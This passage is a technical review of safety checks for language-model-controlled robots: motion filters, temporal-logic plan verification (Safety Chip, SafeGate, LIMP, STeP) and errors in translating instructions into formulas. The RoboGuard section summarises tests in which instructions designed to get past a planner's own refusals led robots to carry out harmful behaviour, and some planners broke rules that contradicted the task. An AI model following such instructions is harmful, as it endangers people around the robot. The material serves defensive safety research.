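A better solution is to avoid states from which a crash is unavoidable. A Hamilton-Jacobi value function marks these states, and a filter can reject actions that lead to them. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), a network learns this function for requirements stated in words, such as which objects to avoid. The filter accepts the policy's action if the action's learned value exceeds a margin. Otherwise, it looks for the closest sampled action whose value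 does. The margin allows for some learning error, but the learned function doesn't prove that an action is safe.

### Safe dead ends

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe dead end as an action that passes the immediate safety check but leaves the policy with no chance of completing the task safely. Another controller might still be able to complete it.

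Their reply, feasible-future decoding, takes into account what the policy is likely to do next. In the simplest case, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a) = \pi(a) \times P(\text{safe completion} \mid a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the action. Suppose the policy prefers going left with probability 0.7 over going right with 0.3. If its chance of finishing safely is 10% after going left and 60% after going right, the scores are 0.07 and 0.18, so the robot should go right.

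Computing these chances exactly would require simulating many possible futures at every step, so the practical version, VICS-G, instead uses simple signs from the robot's recent history, such as failed moves and collisions. It intervenes only when the policy's action looks suspect, such as when it repeats a failed move, and then chooses among the policy's most likely actions.

Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G in simulated homes on three kinds of task with two versions of a policy. The safety cost, which grows with unsafe events, fell by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. A decoder that considered only immediate safety reduced the cost further in all six settings, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points. Part of its lower cost came from ending episodes early.

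The evidence for looking ahead is weaker than these totals suggest, because VICS-G also avoids repeating failed moves. When Nguyen and colleagues removed just the term that estimates future success, the average cost rose in only four of the six settings. In one setting, the term lowered the success rate by 3 points. Running short simulations of the future at one early decision per episode increased the share of tasks completed without any safety cost from 27.9% to 30.2% in one setting. None of these methods guarantees safety, and the tests did not include a physical robot.

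### Policies thrown off by corrections

A correction can also move the robot into a situation that the policy's training data did not cover. A policy trained on direct movements to a basket may be unable to continue after a filter pushes the arm 20 cm to the side.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a physical Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. Without a filter, π0.5 completed 30% of the sponge runs and 45% of the drawer runs, but the arm collided in every run. With a barrier filter, the arm never collided, but the completion rate fell to 5% for both tasks.

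The proposed remedy, InteR-VLA, changes the training data instead of the filter. All policies trained on 200 demonstrations per task, 50 of which were the same for all policies. The other 150 showed either more direct movements, varied paths without obstacles, or different ways around an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs completed without a collision, based on 20 runs per entry. GR00T N1.5 is a vision-language-action model from Nvidia.

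| Additional demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct movements | no | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Direct movements | yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths | yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Ways around obstacles | yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

With 20 runs per entry, a difference between 75% and 90% could easily be chance, unlike one between 5% and 65%. The demonstrations with varied paths helped even though they contained no obstacles, so an engineer does not need to know in advance what will block the robot. The amount of data explains little of the gain, since π0.5 still completed at least half of the sponge runs safely with 50 additional demonstrations instead of 150.

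The drop to 5% is much larger than any drop in the SafeLIBERO averages. One likely reason is that the obstacle blocked the path in every run, so the filter always had to force a detour. Tests in which the obstacle only sometimes blocks the path will underestimate how much a filter can disrupt a policy.

Another approach is to brake along the planned path instead of steering away from it. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind, path-consistent braking, which keeps the robot in situations similar to those the policy was trained on. This works if the obstacle moves away, but the robot cannot finish its task if the obstacle stays in the path.

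The policies still needed the filter after training on better demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, the share of collision-free runs fell from 100% to 80% for the π0.5 policy trained on varied paths and to 65% for the one trained on ways around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, the share fell to 50% and 35%, respectively. The filter prevented every collision in these tests, but 20 collision-free runs are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

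## Experiments with logic checks on language-model task plans before execution

A motion filter can prevent every collision and still let a robot act in a dangerous order, such as entering a workshop before switching off the machine inside. The task plan, often written by a language model, sets this order. Checking the plan takes little computation because it is a short list of named actions, but someone must first state the required order precisely. Temporal logic provides the notation for this.

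### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes what must be true over a sequence of steps. Its basic units are atomic propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the workshop". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, combine them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and operators for time:

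| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p U q | q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that |

Formulas can be nested. For example, G F p means that p becomes true again and again, which suits a robot that must keep returning to its charger. G(p → F q) means that every request p eventually gets a response q.

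Let $w$ stand for "the robot is in the workshop" and $m$ for "the machine is off". The rule "never enter the workshop before the machine is off" could then be

$$\neg w \ \mathsf{U}\ m.$$

This formula is slightly stricter than the sentence, because it also requires the machine to be off at some point. A robot that stays in the corridor all day obeys the sentence but violates the formula if nobody turns the machine off. The "weak until" operator W removes this requirement, so $\neg w \ \mathsf{W}\ m$ also allows a robot that never enters.

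Neither formula protects the robot if someone switches the machine back on, since both impose no further constraint once $m$ has been true. The formula $\mathsf{G}(w \rightarrow m)$ does protect it, because it requires the machine to be off whenever the robot is inside. The person who gave the rule in English may well have meant this.

### From a formula to an automaton

A standard algorithm translates any LTL formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. After each action, the automaton reads which propositions are true and moves to its next state. For $\neg w \ \mathsf{W}\ m$, three states are enough:

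| Present state | Next state if the machine is off | Next state if it is on and the robot is outside | Next state if it is on and the robot is inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | cleared | waiting | violated |
| Cleared | cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated |

A plan passes if it ends in "waiting" or "cleared". Suppose the machine is running, the robot is in the corridor, and there are switches both on a corridor panel and inside the workshop. A language model might propose either of these plans:

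| Step | First plan | State afterwards | Second plan | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to the panel | waiting | go to the panel | waiting |
| 2 | switch the machine off | cleared | enter the workshop | violated |
| 3 | enter the workshop | cleared | switch the machine off | violated |

The automaton accepts the first plan and rejects the second. Both end with the robot in the workshop and the machine off, so a check of the final situation alone would accept both. The automaton also shows that step 2 is the problem, and a program can pass this information back to the language model.

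The check relies on a model of what each action does. The model assumes that "switch the machine off" makes $m$ true, so if the switch sticks, the robot enters the workshop while the machine is running. The check may also miss what happens during an action. If the shortest way to the storeroom leads through the workshop, "go to the storeroom" passes the check unless the model includes the rooms along the way.

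LTL was designed for infinite sequences, but a plan is finite. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, points out that a run that has been safe so far cannot prove that the robot will avoid a place forever. Co-safe formulas, such as $\neg w \ \mathsf{U}\ m$, are those that a finite plan can permanently satisfy. For a rule such as $\mathsf{G}\,\neg w$, the check covers only the current plan, so each new plan needs its own check.

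The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, although Tumova and colleagues write that it is usually much smaller than that in practice. After it is built, checking a plan takes only one lookup per action, so most of the delay in these systems comes from the language model.

### Signal temporal logic

LTL counts steps but doesn't measure metres or seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) does both. Its basic units compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its operators apply to time intervals. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a hot stove for 3 s and come within 0.2 m of its goal in that time. If $d$ is its distance from the stove and $g$ its distance from the goal, the formula is

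$$\mathsf{G}_{[0,3]}(d - 0.5 \ge 0)\ \wedge\ \mathsf{F}_{[0,3]}(0.2 - g \ge 0).$$

An STL formula also has a numerical margin, usually called its robustness, which is positive if the motion satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. G takes the smallest value in the interval, F takes the largest, and ∧ takes the smaller of its two sides. Suppose the robot drives in a straight line and a program samples its position once a second:

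| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the stove, $d$ | 1.55 m | 0.64 m | 0.64 m | 1.46 m |
| Distance from the goal, $g$ | 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.1 m |

The smallest value of $d - 0.5$ is 0.14 and the largest value of $0.2 - g$ is 0.10, so the margin is the smaller of the two, 0.10 m. Every distance in the table could be wrong by almost 0.10 m without changing the verdict. If a reachability analysis proves that the robot stays less than 0.10 m from its planned positions, the real robot also meets the requirement at these four moments.

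A plan that meets the requirement at every sampled time may still violate it between samples. At 1.5 s, this robot is only 0.40 m from the stove. Sampling every half second would give a margin of −0.10 m, and the plan would fail.

### Checking the instruction before planning

A program can catch the bad workshop plan by checking the instruction before planning starts, preventing the language model from writing "enter the workshop" too early, rejecting the finished plan, or stopping the robot just before step 2. A later check can use more recent information about the room, but it may leave the robot halfway through a task.

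Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, argue that some instructions should never reach the planner. In their system, SafeGate, a language model first lists the hazards of an instruction. It considers the task alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot serves. SafeGate matches each hazard to a template that people have written, and fixed rules make the decision:

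- If a severe hazard can't be prevented, SafeGate rejects the instruction.
- If a hazard has no template, the task waits until someone writes one.
- If critical information is missing, SafeGate asks the user for it.
- Otherwise, SafeGate authorises the task.

For the instruction "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", SafeGate might ask how old the daughter is. It then turns the templates into a contract with three parts. Invariants, such as keeping the cup upright, must hold throughout. Guards must hold before a particular action; for example, the daughter might have to be seated before the robot hands her the cup. Abort conditions stop the robot at once. Z3, a widely used SMT solver, checks the plan against the contract.

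Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 instructions, 30 simulated household scenarios and a physical robot. It accepted significantly fewer defective instructions than the other systems they tried, and still accepted a high share of harmless ones. The solver and the decision rules are exact, but they depend on the language model's list of hazards. If the list omits the coffee's temperature, the contract won't include it and the solver will approve the plan.

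### Constraining the plan as the model writes it

SELP, a planner by Wu and colleagues, works on the plan and relies on the instruction being safe. Obi and colleagues describe its three parts as equivalence voting, constrained decoding and domain-specific fine-tuning.

Equivalence voting reduces translation errors. The language model translates the same instruction into LTL several times, and a program groups the logically equivalent formulas and picks one from the largest group. For example, $\neg w \ \mathsf{W}\ m$ and $(\neg w \ \mathsf{U}\ m) \vee \mathsf{G}\,\neg w$ go in the same group. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but not a mistake that the model makes in most of its translations.

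Constrained decoding applies the selected formula while the model writes the plan. A language model writes text in small pieces, choosing each from a list of candidates. The program removes every candidate that would break the formula, so the model can't write "enter the workshop" before "switch the machine off". The finished plan therefore satisfies the formula, but the formula itself may be wrong.

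### Blocking single actions

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) introduced Safety Chip, which checks each action just before the robot carries it out. A person states the rules in English, a language model translates them into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. If the next action would violate a rule, Safety Chip blocks it and sends the planner the reason, so that it can propose a different action.

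Safety Chip also handles rules that require the robot to do something, such as "you must close the fridge if you have ever opened it". If the planner tries to finish with the fridge open, the automaton isn't in an accepting state, so Safety Chip doesn't let it finish. Safety Chip also checks that the automaton can still reach an accepting state, but this doesn't prove that the robot can carry out the actions needed, since the fridge door might be stuck, for example.

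Yang and colleagues tested Safety Chip with GPT-4 on 20 household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, with one to five rules per task. One set of tests used only rules about the order of rooms, and the other used more varied household rules. The safety rate is the share of runs without a rule violation.

| Planner | Room rules: success | Room rules: safety | Household rules: success | Household rules: safety |
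|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% safety rate is expected from the design, because Safety Chip had exact location data from the simulator and the automaton that blocked actions also defined what counted as a violation. The 98% success rate is more informative, because it shows that the planner nearly always found another way after a blocked action. The low safety rate with rules in the prompt was measured with a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may follow such rules better.

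The researchers also tried two tasks with up to ten rules on a Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, and ran each task twice. Safety Chip again had a safety rate of 100% and completed 98% of the runs. With the rules only in the prompt, the safety rate was 34%, and it fell to zero with more than five rules. Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a Python program for the robot, had a safety rate of 55%. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. Safety Chip aborted, while both other planners continued and broke the rules. The researchers assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures in the robot tests, so the results are weak evidence of how often a deployed system would break a rule.

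The gate in *SAGE* (2026) checks whether an action is possible rather than whether it is allowed. For example, it blocks the robot from placing an object in a closed container. In tests with four language models on 38 tasks, it stopped 206 impossible actions. It raised the share of successful steps by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no other checks, but the gain was too small to be significant for planners that already reasoned in a more structured way. In a separate test on 305 household tasks, the gate made plans more valid but no more likely to achieve the right goal.

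### Checking programs with branches

A language model can also write a program with conditions and loops instead of a list of actions. A single run through the automaton then checks only one of the program's possible paths. For example, a program might send the robot straight into the workshop if the panel light is green, and otherwise have it switch the machine off first. A test with a red light would pass, but the green branch is dangerous if green can also mean that the machine is running normally.

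Model checking covers every branch of a program. It turns the program into an automaton, combines it with an automaton for the rule, and searches all reachable pairs of states. If the program has six states and the rule has three, there are at most 18 pairs, so the search is quick even if a loop allows infinitely many runs. Yunhao Yang, Ufuk Topcu and colleagues applied model checking to robot programs written by language models in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024), and used the results to fine-tune the model.

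*SLoSa* (2026) also uses a formal verifier to train language models small enough to run on a robot's own computer. The training reward differs for unreadable answers, impossible actions, safety violations, missed goals and successful plans. Results improved across the model sizes and tasks tested. Such training can make violations rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular plan is safe, so the robot still needs a check during operation.

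### Building the plan from the specification

A program can search an automaton for a good plan as well as use it to reject bad ones. LIMP, which Quartey describes, uses the language model only to translate the instruction into an LTL formula. The formula contains the robot's skills and a description of each object, such as "the cabinet above the fridge". Vision-language models then find these objects in images the robot recorded earlier. A planner looks for a path through the automaton from the start to an accepting state, and each step becomes a movement or a manipulation skill.

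LIMP also solves the problem in the storeroom example. It marks every area that the formula currently forbids as an obstacle on the robot's map, so the path planner finds a route around those areas.

Quartey and coauthors tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. They counted a plan as successful if it met all of the instruction's requirements on place and order. NLMap-SayCan, one of the two baselines, has a language model choose a sequence of skills. All three systems used GPT-4 and had access to the same path planner and object finder.

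| Type of instruction | Number | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple moves | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Detailed object descriptions | 24 | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Complex or indirect wording | 25 | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Complex order | 37 | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Complex order and spatial descriptions | 39 | 79% | 38% | 38% |

On the 76 instructions with a complex order, LIMP succeeded about 72% of the time and each baseline less than 40%. The formula was a disadvantage for indirect requests, such as one in which the user mentions liking fruit and then asks the robot to leave something enjoyable on the yellow sofa. NLMap-SayCan was better at guessing which objects might suit the request.

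LIMP's plans are correct by construction only relative to the formula and the map, either of which can be wrong. About a fifth of the plans failed. Users can inspect and correct the formula before the robot moves, but these results come from the uncorrected first translation.

### Using the numerical margin

*T³ Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) uses STL to check a plan after each of three stages. A language model proposes a sequence of places, assigns times to them, and then writes a program that steers the robot. After each stage, a checker calculates the margin. If it is negative, the language model tries again with the failed attempt in its prompt.

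In tests on 1,000 instructions in three simulated two-dimensional worlds, T³ Planner with GPT-4o succeeded on 84% to 92%, depending on the world, compared with 50% to 61% for an earlier system, AutoTAMP. But people had checked the formulas for T³ Planner, while AutoTAMP had to translate the instructions into formulas itself, and most of its failures were translation errors. The difference in success rates is therefore probably due more to the correct formulas than to T³ Planner's three-stage design.

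Removing the formula from the prompt cut success from 96% to 22% in a world where the robot must collect the right key for each door, but reduced it only slightly in the other two worlds. The method is also slow. Writing the steering program took an average of 2.2 calls to the language model at 18.5 s each, or about 41 s in total. The robot can reuse that program, but a plan that needs several rounds of correction still causes a noticeable wait.

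*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps using the formula while the robot moves. A vision-language model writes one STL formula for the whole task, and a program splits it into subtasks. Every subtask keeps the rules that apply throughout, such as avoiding an obstacle. The controller chooses movements that increase the margin by which the formula is satisfied. If a safety rule fails, the vision-language model receives a report of which rule failed, when and by how much.

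On 49 combinations of simulated tasks and constraints, STeP completed 80% without a violation, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. STeP had an advantage in this comparison because it plans with the positions and shapes of objects, while SmolVLA has to work from images. The tests on a physical robot isolate the effect of the formula better because the baseline was also a model-based planner, but had no specification. STeP outperformed that baseline in all four task categories, by up to 45 percentage points.

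STeP still violated a constraint in 20% of the simulated cases. One likely reason is that its controller weighs the margin against following the planned path and moving smoothly, so it can accept a lower margin in return for a better path. It also looks only a short time ahead. A barrier filter, by contrast, requires every command to meet a safety condition.

### A language model as the checker

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) also translates the task into LTL, but then uses a language model to judge the plan. The model reads each action with its neighbours and decides whether to keep, move or remove it, or to add a missing step. Because no automaton checks the plan, the model's approval does not prove that the plan satisfies the LTL formula.

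The formulas would often be too weak for a proof anyway. For making tea, the published example is

$$\mathsf{F}(\text{heat water}) \wedge \mathsf{F}(\text{add tea}) \wedge \mathsf{F}(\text{serve}),$$

which requires all three actions but not their order. A robot that serves the tea before heating the water satisfies it.

Grigorev and colleagues compared plans for 71 household instructions with reference plans. Plans from a small Llama model contained an average of 16.5 ordering errors. VerifyLLM reduced this to 15.1 when the same model did the checking and to 9.5 with Claude, a much larger model. Without the translation into logic, Claude's figure rose only to 9.8, so nearly all of the improvement came from the language model. The error count is strict, because one extra action at the start shifts every later action and each shifted action counts as an error. The checked plans also still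 lacked about ten actions each.

Learned judges are also unreliable in related tasks. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, cite a test in which 13 vision-language detectors judged whether a robot had succeeded at a manipulation task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### RoboGuard

Safety Chip requires a person to write each rule in terms of particular rooms and objects, which is impractical for a robot that explores unfamiliar buildings. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) instead use a language model to write these rules and an automaton to check plans against them.

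Their system, RoboGuard, starts with a few fixed rules from its designer. In the main experiments there were three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot explores, it builds a scene graph, which lists the regions and objects it has found and how they connect. A language model combines the rules with the graph and writes LTL formulas about the robot's actions. For a construction area, it might write

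$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{construction area}).$$

RoboGuard's language model is separate from the planner and never receives the user's instruction, so a malicious user can't prompt it to ignore the rules. It updates the formulas as the graph changes. For example, there may be no formula about people while the graph contains none, but once the robot finds someone, RoboGuard can forbid it from driving to that spot.

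The second stage combines the formulas into one safety specification and runs the proposed plan through the corresponding automaton. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that meets the specification, which can be standing still if all the formulas are prohibitions.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this stage always returns a plan that is safe according to the specification, because it replaces any plan that fails the automaton's check. As with fail-safe planning, the guarantee holds for any planner, even a hostile one. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the specification captures what the designer meant by "harm". It also covers only the named actions in a finite plan, so RoboGuard has to check every new plan.

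The researchers tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o. The simulated environments came from maps of a laboratory, an office floor and an office park, with regions and objects added or removed at random. The 70 harmful instructions consisted of ten wordings for each of seven dangerous behaviours, and each test used them in three kinds of environment.

| Test in simulation | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
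|---|---|---|
| Safe tasks carried out | 100% | 100% |
| Plainly worded harmful instructions carried out | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Harmful instructions designed to get past the planner's own refusals | 92.3% | 2.3% |

When the instructions were also adapted to RoboGuard, the share of unsafe plans ranged from 2.5% to 5.2%. Later tests by other researchers found weaker protection against other kinds of malicious instructions.

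The physical robot was a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled vehicle with a depth camera and a laser scanner. Without RoboGuard, it carried out all 35 harmful instructions designed to get past the planner's refusals. With RoboGuard, it carried out none of them and still completed all ten safe tasks. The 35 instructions were five wordings each of seven behaviours, so the runs were not fully independent. Even if they had been, this result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 8% at 95% confidence.

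The evidence that RoboGuard doesn't obstruct useful work is even weaker. Ten successes are compatible with RoboGuard wrongly blocking up to 26% of safe tasks. Most of the safe tasks in the study, such as counting chairs or checking whether a door is closed, were also easy to recognise as harmless. Tasks that require the robot to work close to people or hazards would be a harder test.

Each check takes one call to the language model and about 4,300 tokens, the small pieces of text that such models process. Ravichandran and colleagues do not report how long a check takes in seconds, so the effect on the robot's reaction time is unclear.

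The designer can change RoboGuard's rules for a different job. For a robot that helps after a disaster, the researchers dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. With these rules, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans in simulation from 97.5% to 2.5% and still allowed all the safe tasks.

In the simulated office building, 4.3% of harmful instructions got through when the language model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas, and 12.8% when it wrote them directly. The figure without reasoning rose to 25.7% when the researchers made the model's output more random. The automaton enforced every formula it received, so the remaining failures came from formulas that were missing or wrong. Some of the missing formulas involved complicated rules about time, and others involved objects such as a hammer, which the model had to recognise as a possible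 weapon as well as a tool.

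## Studies of errors in the formal specification and in what the robot perceives

A logic check protects people only if the formula expresses what the person meant, its symbols match the objects and places in the room, and each action does what its model predicts. Quartey calls these the intent, world and action interfaces.

### One instruction, three failures

Suppose someone tells a household robot, "Put the pan in the sink, but don't pick it up until the stove is off." Let $p$ stand for "the robot is holding the pan", $s$ for "the stove is off" and $k$ for "the pan is in the sink". A correct formula is

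$$(\neg p \ \mathsf{W}\ s) \wedge \mathsf{F}\,k.$$

Any one of the links can fail while the other two hold:

- The language model translates the instruction as $\mathsf{F}\,s \wedge \mathsf{F}\,k$, which requires both events but not their order. The robot moves the pan first and turns the stove off afterwards.
- The formula is right, but the pan stands on the rear burner and the robot reads the knob of the front one. In the robot's map $s$ is true, while the rear burner is still on.
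- The robot finds the right knob, but its gripper slips before the knob reaches "off". The action model makes $s$ true after every turn of the knob, so the robot goes on to lift the pan.

The checker approves the plan every time, and every time the robot lifts a pan from a hot burner.

### How often translations are correct

Much of the evidence on translation involves the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. A domain file describes the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. A problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A planning program uses both files to search for a plan.

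*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct problem files. Its test checks whether two files describe the same problem, even if their text differs. It turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds any goal facts that the file leaves implicit, and checks whether renaming the objects can make the two graphs identical. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% could be parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Many of the errors were technical, because the models repeatedly added object types that the domain did not use.

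Newer models do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran three models on about 60 Planetarium problems each, with up to two rounds of repair.

| Model | Correct without an example in the prompt | Correct with one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

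Even with 60 correct answers out of 60, the error rate could be as high as 5% at 95% confidence. Planetarium also covers only three simple domains. On problems with durations and quantities, the automatic checks of Rosa and colleagues accepted 93% to 100% of the files from the two stronger models, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference file. A file can differ from the reference and still describe the same task, so the true share of correct files could be anywhere between these figures.

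Informal wording causes relatively few translation errors. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in everyday language. All six translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording and from goals that were hard to express in the planning domain.

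None of these tests covers the third link. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that Planetarium supplies the domain file, so it doesn't test whether a model can write correct preconditions and effects.

The best-known early translator for robots is Lang2LTL, which Jason Xinyu Liu, Ziyi Yang and colleagues published in 2023. It picks out the phrases that name landmarks, links them to a map and translates the rest of the sentence into LTL. A physical robot used it to follow 52 navigation commands in two indoor environments. In *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues tested Lang2LTL on 182 delivery and transport commands. It translated 83% correctly when the prompt included examples from the new task and 54% with only its original examples, which suggests that success on one kind of command is weak evidence of success on another.

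### Automatic correction

AutoTAMP, by Yongchao Chen, Jacob Arkin and colleagues (2024), uses a language model to translate instructions into STL and to correct its own translations. A program first reports syntax errors to the model. After planning, the model compares the resulting motion with the instruction and rewrites the formula if they disagree. Chen and colleagues found that these corrections significantly increased the share of tasks completed.

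The results of Rosa and colleagues depend heavily on how the files are judged. With GPT-4.1-mini on Planetarium, repair raised the share of accepted files from 33% to 50%, but the share of correct files rose only from 18% to 27%. On three other domains, the share of files that exactly matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%, so the repair loop had changed some files that already matched.

A language model critic provided part of the feedback. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files it had accepted misrepresented the task, and eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful to it.

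### Voting and restricted grammars

Sundarsingh and colleagues tested a voting method that builds the formula piece by piece, always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer. It translated 87.4% of the 182 commands correctly.

Disagreement between translations could at least serve as a warning of errors. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a wrong translation shows more disagreement than a correct one; chance would be 50%. The figure was 65.5% for GPT-5.2 translating into STL and 86.7% for a fine-tuned LLaMA model translating into a spatial logic, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The signal for GPT-5.2 is probably weak partly because strong models tend to repeat the same misreading.

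A restricted output grammar forces the model to write a well-formed formula, but most of the errors that matter are well formed. All the files that GPT-4.1-mini wrote without an example could be parsed and used only permitted symbols, yet 27% were correct. Sundarsingh and colleagues give another case. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", GPT-4o misplaced a bracket and wrote the first of these formulas instead of the second, where $m$ means being at the monument and $c$ taking the picture:

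$$\mathsf{F}(m \wedge c) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,m \qquad\qquad \mathsf{F}(m \wedge c \wedge \mathsf{G}\,m).$$

The first formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. Sundarsingh and colleagues found that misplaced brackets caused most of the errors in their tests, and they suggest a notation that doesn't need brackets.

Restricting users to sentences that each have a fixed formal translation is safer, because no language model can mistranslate them. Tumova and colleagues mention LTLMoP, a 2010 program in which people state robot goals in structured English. Users can still choose the wrong sentence or find that no permitted sentence expresses their goal.

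### Human confirmation

LIMP uses fixed rules to translate the automaton back into English statements. The user can check these without reading logic, and the language model tries again if the user corrects them. Expert review made Safety Chip safer, but households usually have no expert, and a user who reads a list of correct statements may not notice that one is missing.

Some instructions also have two reasonable meanings. One command in the dataset of Sundarsingh and colleagues bans the robot from region 5 until it has been to street 4, "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. The command could allow the robot to visit street 4 at any point, or require it to go there before the delivery starts. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first meaning as correct. Only the person who gave the command can confirm which meaning was intended, but asking about every command would soon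 be tiresome.

### Asking only when unsure

ConformalNL2LTL uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask the user for help. It builds the formula one symbol at a time and queries GPT-4o ten times for each symbol. Any answer that appears often enough remains a candidate. If there is only one candidate, the program uses it. If there are several, the program queries a second model, DeepSeek V3, with the same question and keeps only the candidates common to both models. If more than one remains, the user chooses.

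The threshold for "often enough" comes from 200 calibration instructions with known formulas. For each instruction, the program finds the step where the correct answer was least frequent in either model's replies, and records that frequency. For a target of 95%, the threshold is the tenth lowest of the 200 recorded values. If that value is 30%, an answer must appear in at least three of the ten replies to remain a candidate.

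The theorem states that the finished formula is equivalent to the instruction with a probability of at least 95%. This probability covers the whole formula, including the steps where a person helped. It has several limits:

- Like other conformal guarantees, it is an average and holds only if new instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration instructions. The program must also keep the same settings.
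- The user must always choose the correct answer when it is on offer.
- "Correct" means the reading that the authors of the calibration set chose, which may differ from the user's.
- It covers only the first link. The formula can be right while the robot looks at the wrong burner.

The remaining 5% includes cases where the user sees that no candidate is right and stops the program. It also includes silent errors, in which GPT-4o gives the same wrong answer almost every time, so the program doesn't ask the user.

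Sundarsingh and colleagues first tested the method on instructions like those used for calibration, then on unfamiliar ones about sending messages, greeting people and exploring.

| Target | Familiar: correct | Familiar: formulas that needed a person | Unfamiliar: correct | Unfamiliar: formulas that needed a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
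| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

The second model saves the user a lot of work. Without it, 30% to 36.5% of the familiar formulas needed a person's help. On unfamiliar instructions, however, the program asked for help too rarely. At the 95% target, about a fifth of the translations failed, but it asked for help with only 3.5% of them.

SCP-NL2TL screens out unfamiliar instructions before translating the rest into formulas. It then scores each formula by how much repeated translations disagree and by how well the formula, translated back into English, matches the instruction, and rejects those that score poorly. Its theorem limits the share of all instructions that produce an accepted but wrong formula. If that limit is 5% and the program accepts half of all instructions, up to 10% of the accepted formulas may be wrong.

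The program can accept more instructions when the score is better at identifying wrong translations. Suppose the translator is wrong 20% of the time and the program may accept wrong translations for at most 5% of all instructions. A score that identified every error would let it accept 85% of instructions, while a score unrelated to errors would let it accept only 25%. With the weak warning signs measured for GPT-5.2, a robot would have to refuse many instructions that had been translated correctly.

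### Wrong objects and outdated maps

A labelling function links the formula to the robot's surroundings by listing the propositions that are true in each state, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". Verification assumes that these labels are correct. Tumova and colleagues note that some propositions change while the robot stands still, for example when a person takes a cup off the table.

Quartey's tests with LIMP give a rough measure of this second link. Of 150 instructions, about 130 produced plans with the right order of steps, but only about 118 of those plans also met every spatial requirement. Errors in identifying objects and places probably account for most of the roughly 12 that did not. Misclassification by the object detectors was the main source of error in LIMP's grounding. Users can view the detected objects in three dimensions but cannot correct wrong detections in the program.

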